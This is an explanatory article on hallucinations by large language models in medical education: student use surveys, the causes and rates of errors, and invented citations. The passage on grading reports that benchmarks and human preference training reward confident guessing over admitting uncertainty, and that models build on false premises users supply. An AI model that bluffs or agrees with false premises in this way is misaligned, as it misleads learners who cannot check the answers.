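# Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Biomedical Education and the Defences Against Them

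## What counts as a hallucination, and how medical students use chatbots

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. Students of medicine, nursing, pharmacy and other health professions now study with these chatbots, asking them for explanations, summaries and practice questions. Some of the answers are fluent but wrong. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, though they disagree about whether that is the right word and which errors it covers.

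An LLM answers a question by continuing the text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, given everything before it. Training on a very large body of writing sets those probabilities. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. No step in this process looks up a fact or labels a sentence true or false. Many chatbots can now search the web or a set of documents before they answer, but they still generate the answer one token at a time.

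*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommended tetracycline for a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and being tested for Lyme disease. Amoxicillin is the safe choice in pregnancy, but tetracyclines treat Lyme disease in other patients, so the wrong drug sounds about as plausible as the right one.

### What the word covers

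A common definition of hallucination is output that reads plausibly but is false, fabricated or unsupported by the source it relies on. Kim and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any misleading medical content. The narrower definition contains two tests, which Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls factuality and faithfulness. Factuality is agreement with established knowledge, and faithfulness, or source support, is agreement with the text that the model works from or cites. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. An accurate summary of a ten-year-old guideline is faithful to its source but may be bad advice, while a true statement that cites an irrelevant article is factual but not faithful.

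Most of the medical examples below come from Kim and colleagues' taxonomy. The simplest is a false fact, which can be checked in any textbook. For example, a student asks about the mechanism of congestive heart failure and reads that lung infections are its main cause. Another kind of hallucination contradicts the case supplied, and can be found by checking the answer against the case. For example, the notes record a severe penicillin allergy, but the answer is to prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. An unsupported claim adds something that the source never contained. In one recording, a speaker described falling ill with a virus, and the transcription program inserted "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that the speaker had not mentioned and that does not exist.

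An outdated recommendation is harder to catch because it was once correct. A student who asks for the current hypertension guideline may get a protocol that a newer one has replaced, and checking it against an old textbook won't reveal the error. A chatbot may also invent a reference, for example by citing a phase III trial that never took place as evidence that a new cancer drug is 90% effective.

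Some cases are less clear. One summary changed a patient's denial of "edema" to a denial of "leg swelling", which Kim and colleagues list as a hallucination because edema can affect any part of the body. That is a strict reading, since a patient who denies swelling anywhere also denies it in the legs.

Leaving out the decisive fact without stating anything false is a different fault from hallucination. Physicians find the two hard to tell apart, as Kim and colleagues discovered when seven annotators with medical degrees or advanced clinical training marked up LLM answers about 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One patient had months of fatigue, weak legs and teeth that fell out. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, put the events in order but left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, an operation that can cause lasting nutritional deficiencies. One annotator flagged the omission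 as crucial. Another objected to the handling of two clinic visits but thought the content accurate, and a third objected that GPT-4o had put some findings at the wrong point in the timeline.

Across all cases, the annotators' agreement was 0.272 on the type of hallucination and 0.347 on clinical risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues call this moderate, but it looks low for a label on which hallucination rates depend. Another reason to count omissions separately is that a reader can check each sentence of an answer against a source, but has to know the subject already to notice what is missing.

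A clinical dispute is not a hallucination either, and the most exact definition on offer helps to show why. Cossio takes it from the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let f(s) be the one correct output for an input s, and let h[i] be the model after training stage i. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

∀i ∃s such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s),

that is, if at every stage of training there is at least one input that it gets wrong. All of this rests on there being one correct output. Where two current guidelines set different thresholds for starting a drug, no single f(s) exists, and an answer that follows either guideline is defensible. It becomes a hallucination if it credits the threshold to the wrong guideline, or states that all guidelines agree.

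### The quarrel over the word

In medicine a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, as Cossio points out, and an LLM has no senses. "Confabulation", which Kim and colleagues mention as an alternative, comes from neurology, where it describes patients with memory loss who fill the gaps with false memories without intending to deceive. That is closer to what LLMs do, though it still compares a program to a patient. According to Heydari and Alavi's *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), Hatem and colleagues proposed "AI misinformation" in 2023. This term avoids the psychiatric comparison but fits some cases badly, such as a true statement with the wrong citation.

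The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the term "bullshit" to "hallucination", using Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. They prefer it partly because "hallucination" suggests a fault in perception that engineers might find and repair. On their account, the same process produces both true and false sentences, so there is no separate fault to find. One can object that "bullshit" also misdescribes a program, because indifference to truth is an attitude and a program has neither attitudes nor senses.

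Researchers have not settled on a term for hallucinations, so Heydari and Alavi also had to search for "confabulation", "fabricated information", "spurious citation" and several other phrases to find the relevant papers. They also report that the field has no agreed working definition, which makes it hard to compare error rates from different studies.

### What students use chatbots for

Medical students use chatbots mostly to have things explained. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* (Xu, Speakman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 177 students at 14 US medical schools in late 2024. Of the 157 who had used ChatGPT, 74.5% had used it to understand difficult concepts or terms and 61.1% to prepare for exams. For clinical work, 42.7% had used it to generate differential diagnoses (lists of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and 21.0% to help write clinical notes. More than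 half of those who used it for notes were in their first two years of medical school.

Surveys of this kind depend on memory. For *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students* (2026), Brody, Schwindt and colleagues instead had 71 students at two US schools keep a digital diary of seven entries over 21 days. AI took up 19% of their study time, or about 36 of the 186 minutes in each three-day entry. The share was 31% among third- and fourth-year students and 16% among first- and second-years. Simplified explanations were again the most common use. Brody and colleagues class most of the use as passive, meaning that students ask for an explanation or summary and do not question it further.

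Interviews give more detail about how students use chatbots. For *AI Use or Non-use by First-Year Medical Students*, Simoni, Mengual and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students in Spain in 2024. Some used a chatbot to clarify a term from a lecture. Others asked for an overview of a new topic before going to the textbook. In a small UK study of final-year exam preparation, *Examining Learning Resources Used by Year 5 Medical Students for UKMLA Preparation*, one student described pasting practice questions they had got wrong into ChatGPT and having it explain the right answer.

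It is harder to say how many students do this, because each survey asked a different question. The highest figure comes from *ChatGPT in medical education* (AlAlwan and Lone, 2026), which found that almost all respondents at a single Saudi university had tried ChatGPT. A wider Saudi survey, *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* (Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues, 2026), covered nursing, pharmacy and allied health as well as medicine. Other figures come from Japan, in *Perceptions and Intentions to Use Generative AI Among First-Year Medical Students* (Tajima, Kasai and colleagues, 2025); Germany, in *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany* (Fußhöller, Lechner and colleagues, 2025); Canada, in *Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students*; and Syria, in *Experiences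 and Perceptions of Clinical and Graduate Medical Students Regarding AI*. The lowest figure, from *Health Professional Students' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* (Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues, 2026), covers only clinical placements and is based on a French sample made up mainly of nursing students.

| Survey | Country and sample | Fieldwork | Result |
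|---|---|---|---|
| AlAlwan and Lone | Saudi Arabia, 328 medical students | Aug–Oct 2025 | 97.6% had used ChatGPT |
| Brody and colleagues | US, 71 osteopathic students | Apr–May 2025 | 90% had used AI for study |
| Xu and colleagues | US, 177 medical students | Aug–Dec 2024 | 88.7% had used ChatGPT |
| Tajima and colleagues | Japan, 118 first-year medical students | Apr 2025 | 84.7% had used generative AI |
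| Almeshari and colleagues | Saudi Arabia, 435 health professions students | Apr–Aug 2025 | 82% use LLMs to clarify medical topics |
| *Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students* | Canada, 167 medical students | published 2025 | 78.9% were active users |
| Fußhöller and colleagues | Germany, 84 medical students | May–Aug 2024 | 76.2% had used ChatGPT for their studies |
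| *Experiences and Perceptions of Clinical and Graduate Medical Students Regarding AI* | Syria, 400 clinical and graduate students | published 2026 | 57% had used AI for study or exam preparation |
| Kotzki and colleagues | France, 388 health professions students | Jul–Sep 2025 | 52.6% had used generative AI on placements |

None of these samples is random, and some response rates are very low (4.3% in Canada, 5.3% for the US diaries and 8.5% in France). Students who like AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. It still seems fairly safe to conclude that most students in most of these places use chatbots.

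Use is also rising. The best figure comes from *Integrating generative AI into physiotherapy education*, in which daily use among physiotherapy students rose from 13% in a 2024 survey to 57% in 2025. The programme had meanwhile built generative AI into its teaching, which may explain some of the increase.

Three quarters of the students surveyed by Almeshari and colleagues agreed that LLMs may give wrong information, but only 18% had attended any training on them. Knowing that LLMs make mistakes does not lead everyone to check for them. Nearly half of the ChatGPT users in the survey by Xu and colleagues cross-checked its answers half the time or less.

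### Why an error costs a learner more

Kim and colleagues argue that non-experts have difficulty recognising medical hallucinations, which use the right terminology and seem logical. A cardiologist who reads that lung infections are the main cause of heart failure will notice the error because it contradicts what they know. A first-year student may have asked the question because they had nothing to compare the answer with. Kim and colleagues base their argument on earlier literature and did not test it on students, whose ability to spot errors has to be measured by experiment.

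The error can then do further damage, because the student judges new information partly by the false belief. If a vignette (a short written patient case) describes a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the same student may look for an infection and choose antibiotics. When a later answer correctly recommends diuretics, the standard drugs for clearing the excess fluid, it looks odd to the student.

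However, students do not treat patients unsupervised, and lectures, exams and supervisors will correct many of their mistakes, whereas an error that a practising doctor misses can reach a patient the same day. The greater risk for students is that they do not notice an error and go on believing it. Some common habits also weaken the usual corrections. The UK student with the practice questions got the right answer from the question bank but the reasons from ChatGPT, and had no answer key to check those reasons against. The Spanish students who began with an overview read the chatbot's version of a topic before the textbook's. One interviewee told Simoni and colleagues, "It has fooled me a few times with the wrong answers," but the student could count only the errors they had noticed.

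### How little of the research involves learners

In November 2026, Heydari and Alavi published a scoping review, which surveys the kinds of evidence that exist on a question. They searched four databases for English-language work on hallucinations in medical education and healthcare from January 2018 to July 2026. The search returned 2,051 records, of which 842 were duplicates. Screening left 69 full texts, and 21 met the criteria. Five of the 21 were empirical studies or evaluations of models, and 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion.

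Going by the review's descriptions, none of the five studies tested medical learners. One, by Kim and colleagues, evaluated models and surveyed 75 professionals, including 29 researchers, 23 physicians and 15 data analysts, with no category for students. Another tested eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems. Two more tested systems that look up material before answering, one for urology and one for medical images. The fifth is closest to education because it concerns AI support for self-directed learners, but it was not specific to medicine and did not evaluate the system with users.

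This affects how far readers can rely on the review's advice. Its passage on AI literacy, which recommends teaching students to question and verify what they read, cites five sources. Four are reviews or opinion pieces, and the fifth is the pharmacy test of AI systems. The advice may well be right, and Heydari and Alavi state that they did not use opinion sources to judge whether interventions work. Still, many such papers can recommend a strategy without showing that it is effective.

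Some research on learners falls outside the 21 sources that Heydari and Alavi reviewed. One example, which they cite in their introduction, is a 2025 study in which Zhou and colleagues measured how well general practice trainees recognise AI hallucinations.

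## Why models produce false medical statements, and how often

Most evidence on medical hallucinations comes from testing models without student participants. These tests help explain where false statements come from and how common they are, but they cannot show what a learner would believe.

### Training on likely text

Pretraining, the first stage of an LLM's training, uses a very large body of writing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model would generally still make errors even if it were trained only on true sentences.

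Their proof connects writing to judging. Suppose we use the model as a judge, and count a sentence as "judged true" whenever the model's own probability for it is above a certain cut-off. We test this judge on a mixture, half of it true sentences and half plausible false ones picked at random. If it misjudges a share m of the mixture, then the model's error rate when it writes is at least

2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

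Here |V| is the number of valid sentences and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right (a birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones). The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities at the cut-off differ from the actual frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to push it towards zero. When both terms are small, roughly 2m remains, so a model that separates true from false badly will also write falsehoods, even if its training text contains no errors.

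The share m must be large for facts that follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model that hasn't been trained on the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues show that, for such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the number of facts appearing once in a sample can be used to estimate how much the sample missed.

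A program can still avoid hallucination entirely if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. *Hallucination is Inevitable* reaches the opposite conclusion because its proof requires the one correct output for every input, so "I don't know" counts as an error.

### Facts that are rare in the training text

SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of clinical terms, gives every concept an arbitrary identification number, so a model cannot work out the number for asthma from what it knows about the disease. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models had to attach these numbers to medical concepts in a text. When they could not look the numbers up, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the ones they gave did not exist. When each distinct number was counted only once, the range was 19.5%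 to 52.5%. The second range is probably higher because the models repeated the correct numbers for common concepts but made up a different number each time for the rest. Letting the models look the numbers up almost eliminated the problem.

Much of medicine is less arbitrary than this. A drug whose name ends in "-olol" is nearly always a beta blocker, and much of physiology follows from a few mechanisms, so a model can often get a fact right even if it wasn't in the training data. Numbers are harder to infer this way. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. Wrong numerical thresholds accounted for 42.4% of them, errors in the strength or logic of a recommendation for 23.7%, and invented attributions for only 10.2%. This fits the theory, but guidelines contain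 so many thresholds that many of the errors would be expected to involve them anyway.

### Outdated, conflicting and false sources

Real training text also contains errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce these errors, and that later training removes some of them, such as common misconceptions. Outdated recommendations are probably harder to remove. When a cardiology society revises a threshold, years of articles, lecture notes and exam questions still give the old one, so a model may remain more likely to produce the old figure than the new one long after the change. If a model's training ended before the revision, its training data won't include the new figure.

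In the cardiology study, an automatic checker flagged 606 apparent errors, and 371 remained after excluding the checker's own mistakes. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations, 37 came from different versions of a guideline, and 50 came from differences between sources. Outdated and conflicting sources therefore accounted for nearly a quarter of the real discrepancies, at least in a specialty whose guidelines change often.

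### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. At this stage they could teach it to output "I don't know" when its best answer is a guess. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

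If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever its guess has any chance of being right. For example, an answer about a drug's half-life with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth grades answers on a scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

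A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t).

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1−p)t/(1−t). Multiplying this by (1−t) gives p − t, so answering beats "I don't know" only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9. For t = 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

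Some human exams, including India's medical school entrance exam, NEET, already deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold added to the instructions of benchmarks that model developers already use. They think a few extra hallucination tests would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it shows only what a developer who optimises for benchmark scores will tend to get, not what share of false medical answers arises this way. A developer can also penalise wrong answers in its own training, even if leaderboards don't change. Human raters may matter as much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, and that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible fabrication can then earn more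 reward than an admission of ignorance, however benchmarks are scored.

The remedy also depends on the model estimating p accurately. If it assigns 90% probability to an answer that is right only 60% of the time, it will guess at a threshold of 0.75 and lose points on average. Evidence on how well models estimate p is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models estimate their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false questions. However, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI data showing that GPT-4's estimates were good after pretraining but worse after the later training stage.

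### False details in the question

Models sometimes produce false statements because the user's question contains a mistake, as when a student misremembers the name of a syndrome and asks how to treat it. Medical texts that ask how to treat a named disease go on to describe the treatment and hardly ever say that the disease does not exist, so the model is likely to invent a treatment. Training on human preferences can make this worse, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

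In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, tested how leading models respond to false medical details. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* says the researchers wrote fictional vignettes, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave these to the models, first without and then with a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. According to eMarketer, a market research company, the study used 300 vignettes and six models, which elaborated on the false detail or otherwise returned inaccurate information in 50% to 82% of outputs. The warning cut the average by a third, from 66% to 44%, though one of the senior researchers said it cut errors "nearly in half".

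*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes tests that plant a nonexistent disease as unlike real-world use because they misrepresent the case on purpose. That seems fair as a point about frequency, since the 66% applies only to questions that contain a false detail. If 2% of a student's questions did, and the model elaborated on the false detail in two thirds of them, a little over 1% of its answers would be affected. But a student who makes such a mistake is the one who most needs correcting, and the model usually builds on the mistake.

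Newer models may do better. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a trade press report on a 2026 study by the same group, states that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. The weakness remained in mid-2026, when Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. They included a fabricated element in 45 of the questions, such as a non-existent bracket system listed among real ones. In 98 of the 225 answers to those 45 questions (44%), the model described a non-existent appliance or device at some length and without hedging.

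### Failures of reasoning

A model can also have every fact it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose doctors first suspected pneumonia and later confirmed congestive heart failure. When asked for the final diagnosis, the model answers "pneumonia", which appears in the notes as a suspicion that the doctors later dropped.

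Liao and colleagues tested BioMistral-7B, a small model trained on medical papers, with 962 questions about real hospital discharge summaries. The model answered 74.1% of questions correctly when given one summary, 62.3% when given two, and 38.9% when given three. The longer records also contained the answers, so the model seems to have had difficulty finding and combining the evidence.

One remedy is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so it does not have to produce the answer all at once. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model that spells the word out letter by letter reliably gets the correct answer, 1.

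Kim and colleagues tested the same idea in medicine, with 11 models on seven tasks that covered medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining errors attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and the rest mostly to missing knowledge.

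Failures of reasoning and knowledge can overlap. In the study by Liao and colleagues, where one answer could carry both labels, GPT-4o labelled 82.2% of the wrong answers as incomplete reasoning and 98.0% as factual errors. The answer "pneumonia" is both a false statement about the patient and a failure to reason through the whole case. Other tasks, such as giving a SNOMED number, require no reasoning, so a model that invents one makes only a factual error.

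Kim and colleagues also compared seven general-purpose models with four trained specifically on medical text. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and only 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma, Google's medical model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and strong reasoning rather than from narrow medical training.

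Size may explain much of the gap between medical and general models, because open medical models tend to be small. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) lists ten, nine of which have 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, far below the leading general models. A fair test of medical training would compare the same model before and after that training. Whatever the cause, the gap still affects students choosing between tools, and they have no reason to trust a model more because it is labelled medical.

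### How often models err on exam questions

Exam questions are the closest match to what students ask. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* (Andrei, Giet and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 through their ordinary web pages in October 2025. The 437 multiple-choice questions came from a French qualifying exam for nurse anaesthetists, the European diploma for anaesthetists and a practice version of the diploma. Each question had four to six options, any number of which could be correct, and the models had to identify all the correct ones and explain why.

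Mean scores ranged from 86% to 94%. The diploma's pass marks in 2025 were 67% and 73.5%, and GPT-3.5 had scored 70.5% when the same group tested it in 2023. These scores count each option separately, though, so an answer with one of five options wrong still scores 80%. Two examiners jointly reviewed the answers that scored below 100% on the French exam and the diploma. They called an error a hallucination if the model seemed to have understood the question but gave false or unsupported medical information. They called it confusion if the model had misread ambiguous or complex wording but otherwise reasoned sensibly.

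| Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse anaesthetists, 100 questions: hallucination | 11% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Nurse anaesthetists: confusion | 8% | 13% | 14% | 8% |
| European diploma, 219 questions: hallucination | 16.4% | 14.2% | 18.3% | 20.1% |
| European diploma: confusion | 23.3% | 24.2% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

The differences in hallucination between the models are small enough to be chance. On the diploma, between 38% and 49% of answers contained at least one wrong judgement of either kind, despite mean scores of 86–89%. A student who copies such an answer into their notes records a wrong option whichever kind of error caused it.

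Andrei and colleagues infer that a student could encounter false information in roughly one in every five to ten queries. This is a guess based on exam questions, and the true rate could be higher or lower. A question about what a term means is usually easier than a diploma question, so everyday rates may be lower. However, the examiners looked for hallucinations only when the model chose a wrong option, so they did not count false explanations of right answers, even though most students come for the explanation. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training text, which would inflate the scores.

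### Rates for newer models

The models that Andrei and colleagues tested were more than a year old by December 2026. There are few newer figures, and several come from developers. OpenAI measured inaccuracies on HealthBench Hard, its own set of difficult health conversations. The error rate was 15.8% for GPT-4o and 12.9% for o3, an early reasoning model. For GPT-5, it was 3.6% in the ordinary mode and 1.6% in the version that reasons before answering.

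In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported on the health questions people actually ask, which produce billions of messages a week. The share of responses that OpenAI's automatic monitors flagged for at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. This is a large relative improvement, but the absolute change depends on the starting rate. A 71% fall would take a rate of 10% to 2.9%, or a rate of 1% to 0.3%.

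*RxScribe Bench* (2026) reports how often three 2026 models fabricated entries when reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. GPT-5.6 fabricated 8.9% of the entries it gave, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.8% and Claude Opus 5 16.4%. In the entries about medicines, most fabrications were generic drug names. These are another example of rare facts, because the prescriptions never print them and the model has to supply them from its training. Reading a prescription is very different from explaining heart failure to a first-year student, and none of these figures covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

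GPT-3.5's 70.5% no longer indicates how well chatbots do on anaesthesiology exams, and GPT-4o's 15.8% on hard health conversations has been superseded by GPT-5's much lower rates on the same test. The results of Omar and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues cover models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models would very likely do better, but a lower figure from a different test cannot replace those results.

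### Why the rates cannot be compared

Setting the main results side by side shows the difficulty.

| Source | Task | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Difficult health conversations | An inaccuracy | 1.6% (GPT-5, reasoning version) |
| *RxScribe Bench* | Reading prescriptions | A fabricated entry | 8.9–16.4% |
| *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* | Coding medical terms without a lookup | A code that does not exist | 10.9–19.3% |
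| Andrei and colleagues | Anaesthesiology exams | False medical content in an answer with a wrong option | 11–20.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Seven medical tasks | A response with any hallucination | Median 23.4% for general models, 48.7% for medical ones |
| eMarketer, on Omar and colleagues | Vignettes with a planted false detail | Elaborating on the detail | 50–82% |
| Allaf and Ozcan | Orthodontic questions, 45% with a false premise | Any unsupported element | 89.8% |

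The tests in this table used different kinds of questions and prompts, so the more than fiftyfold gap between orthodontics and difficult health conversations doesn't show how much worse models are at orthodontics. Nearly half of the orthodontic questions were trick questions. Andrei and colleagues also asked for all the correct answers without inviting the models to abstain. Prompt wording can affect the results, since a one-line warning changed the average in the vignette test by 22 percentage points.

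The measured error rate can depend heavily on how an error is defined. Allaf and Ozcan calculated three rates from the same 500 answers. The rate was 89.8% when they included every answer with a citation that their database search did not confirm, 74.2% when they left out citations for which the search itself had failed, and 13.0% when they counted only content that could change a patient's treatment, such as an invented protocol. The ranking of the five models also changed. Their rates ranged from 73% to 100% under the broadest definition and from 10% to 16% under the narrowest, where no two models differed reliably.

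Reported error rates also depend on whether researchers count wrong answers or wrong statements. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) splits a model's written reasoning into separate claims and judges each one. If every statement has a 2% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, about 33% of 20-statement answers will contain at least one falsehood, so either 2% or 33% could accurately be reported as the model's error rate.

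Ogundoyin and colleagues measured accuracy per chatbot rather than per answer or statement. They tested 1,500 custom medical chatbots built on OpenAI's models and published in its online store, asking each one a clinical question five times. An LLM judge (a language model that grades the output of another) scored between 25% and 30% of the chatbots below a cut-off for accuracy, which does not mean that 25–30% of their answers were false. The number of conversations a chatbot had attracted had almost no correlation with its accuracy, which suggests that students should not choose a chatbot by its popularity.

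Finally, the checker can be wrong. In the cardiology study, the automatic checker flagged 606 errors, of which 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own mistakes. Reporting the raw count would have more than doubled the hallucination rate.

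## Invented references and citations that do not support the claim

References should be the easiest part of a chatbot's answer to check, because a student can look up each cited document. A long list of references can also make an answer look as if someone has already checked it.

### How a model composes a reference

Suppose a student wants a paper on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage and asks a model that has no search tool. The model generates the reference one token at a time, like any other text. It starts with a surname, most likely that of someone who publishes on brain haemorrhage. The title combines words common in such titles, the journal is one that prints such papers, and the year is recent. Each part is a reasonable guess given the parts before it, but nothing ensures that the people named wrote this paper.

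A model may correctly reproduce the reference to a famous paper, but it is more likely to guess the reference to an obscure one, because that is a rare fact. Seifi and Seyfi (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, when they asked three models for references on ten topics in neurological intensive care. The models invented 6.7% of the references on blood pressure after brain haemorrhage, a subject with several large trials, and 50% of those on combining several kinds of brain monitoring, which has no large randomised trials. This is weak evidence because there were only 30 references per topic.

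Invented references look genuine because their parts are familiar. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes correctly formatted references that attach real authors' names to titles nobody has published. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 2.5 million papers for references to works that do not exist. The real researchers named in these references had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. A student who recognises a name may therefore trust the reference more.

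Identifiers are harder to guess because they cannot be worked out from a paper's subject. A DOI is a code that leads to a paper's web page, and a PMID is a paper's number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. In the test by Seifi and Seyfi, 54.1% of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the others. A missing identifier is therefore a warning sign, but a reference that has one may still be invented. Of the 85 invented references, 36 had a wrong identifier and three had one that worked.

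### Four ways a reference can fail

A paper cited by a language model may not exist. If it does exist, the reference may still give the wrong year, author or DOI, which wastes the reader's time but doesn't necessarily undermine the claim.

A paper may also exist but have been retracted, meaning the journal has withdrawn it, usually for serious error or misconduct. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. The paper is still easy to find, and many later articles cite it, mostly to criticise it, so a model could easily give a correct reference to it. Seifi and Seyfi's scoring would count that reference as fully accurate.

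Finally, a sound paper may not support the sentence that cites it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 generated the claim that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups. The cited source had concluded that the evidence did not support this assumption. The link worked and the paper was on the right subject, so a reader would have had to open the paper to notice the error.

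*When fluency outpaces provenance* also separates whether a source exists from whether it supports a claim, and adds the question of whether it suits the reader's purpose. For example, a trial in adults may fully support a sentence about adults but be a poor guide to treating a child.

### How often models invent references

The first studies found very high rates of invented references. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues found that ChatGPT had invented 47% of 115 references and that only 7% were both real and accurate. In *Learning to Fake It* (2023), Gravel and colleagues found that 69% of the references in ChatGPT's answers to medical questions were invented. Both results are now out of date because they describe ChatGPT as it was in early 2023.

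Models without search still invent references. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi turned search off, asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for 100 references each, and explicitly told them not to fabricate any. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Across the three models, another 26.7% of references were to real papers but contained errors.

In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, published in November 2026, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues used the free versions of ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity without logging in, which is closer to what a student in a hurry might do. They asked each chatbot, in Italian, for ten articles on each of three topics, and made each request three times. The chatbots supplied 190 of the 360 articles requested. The rest of the output was error messages, websites, videos and other material that was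 not a journal article. The details were exactly right for 128 of the 190, while 22 could not be traced to any real paper.

The results also varied between identical requests. ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4o, gave 12 exactly correct references in its first two answers about human papillomavirus vaccination. In the third, it gave only one such reference and invented almost all the others. A student who had found the first list reliable would have had no warning about the third.

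Language models may cite textbooks even less reliably than journal articles. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested models on a periodontology exam. In one condition, about 62% of the journal articles that GPT-5 cited were fully verifiable, compared with 36% of the books.

### What search fixes and what it leaves

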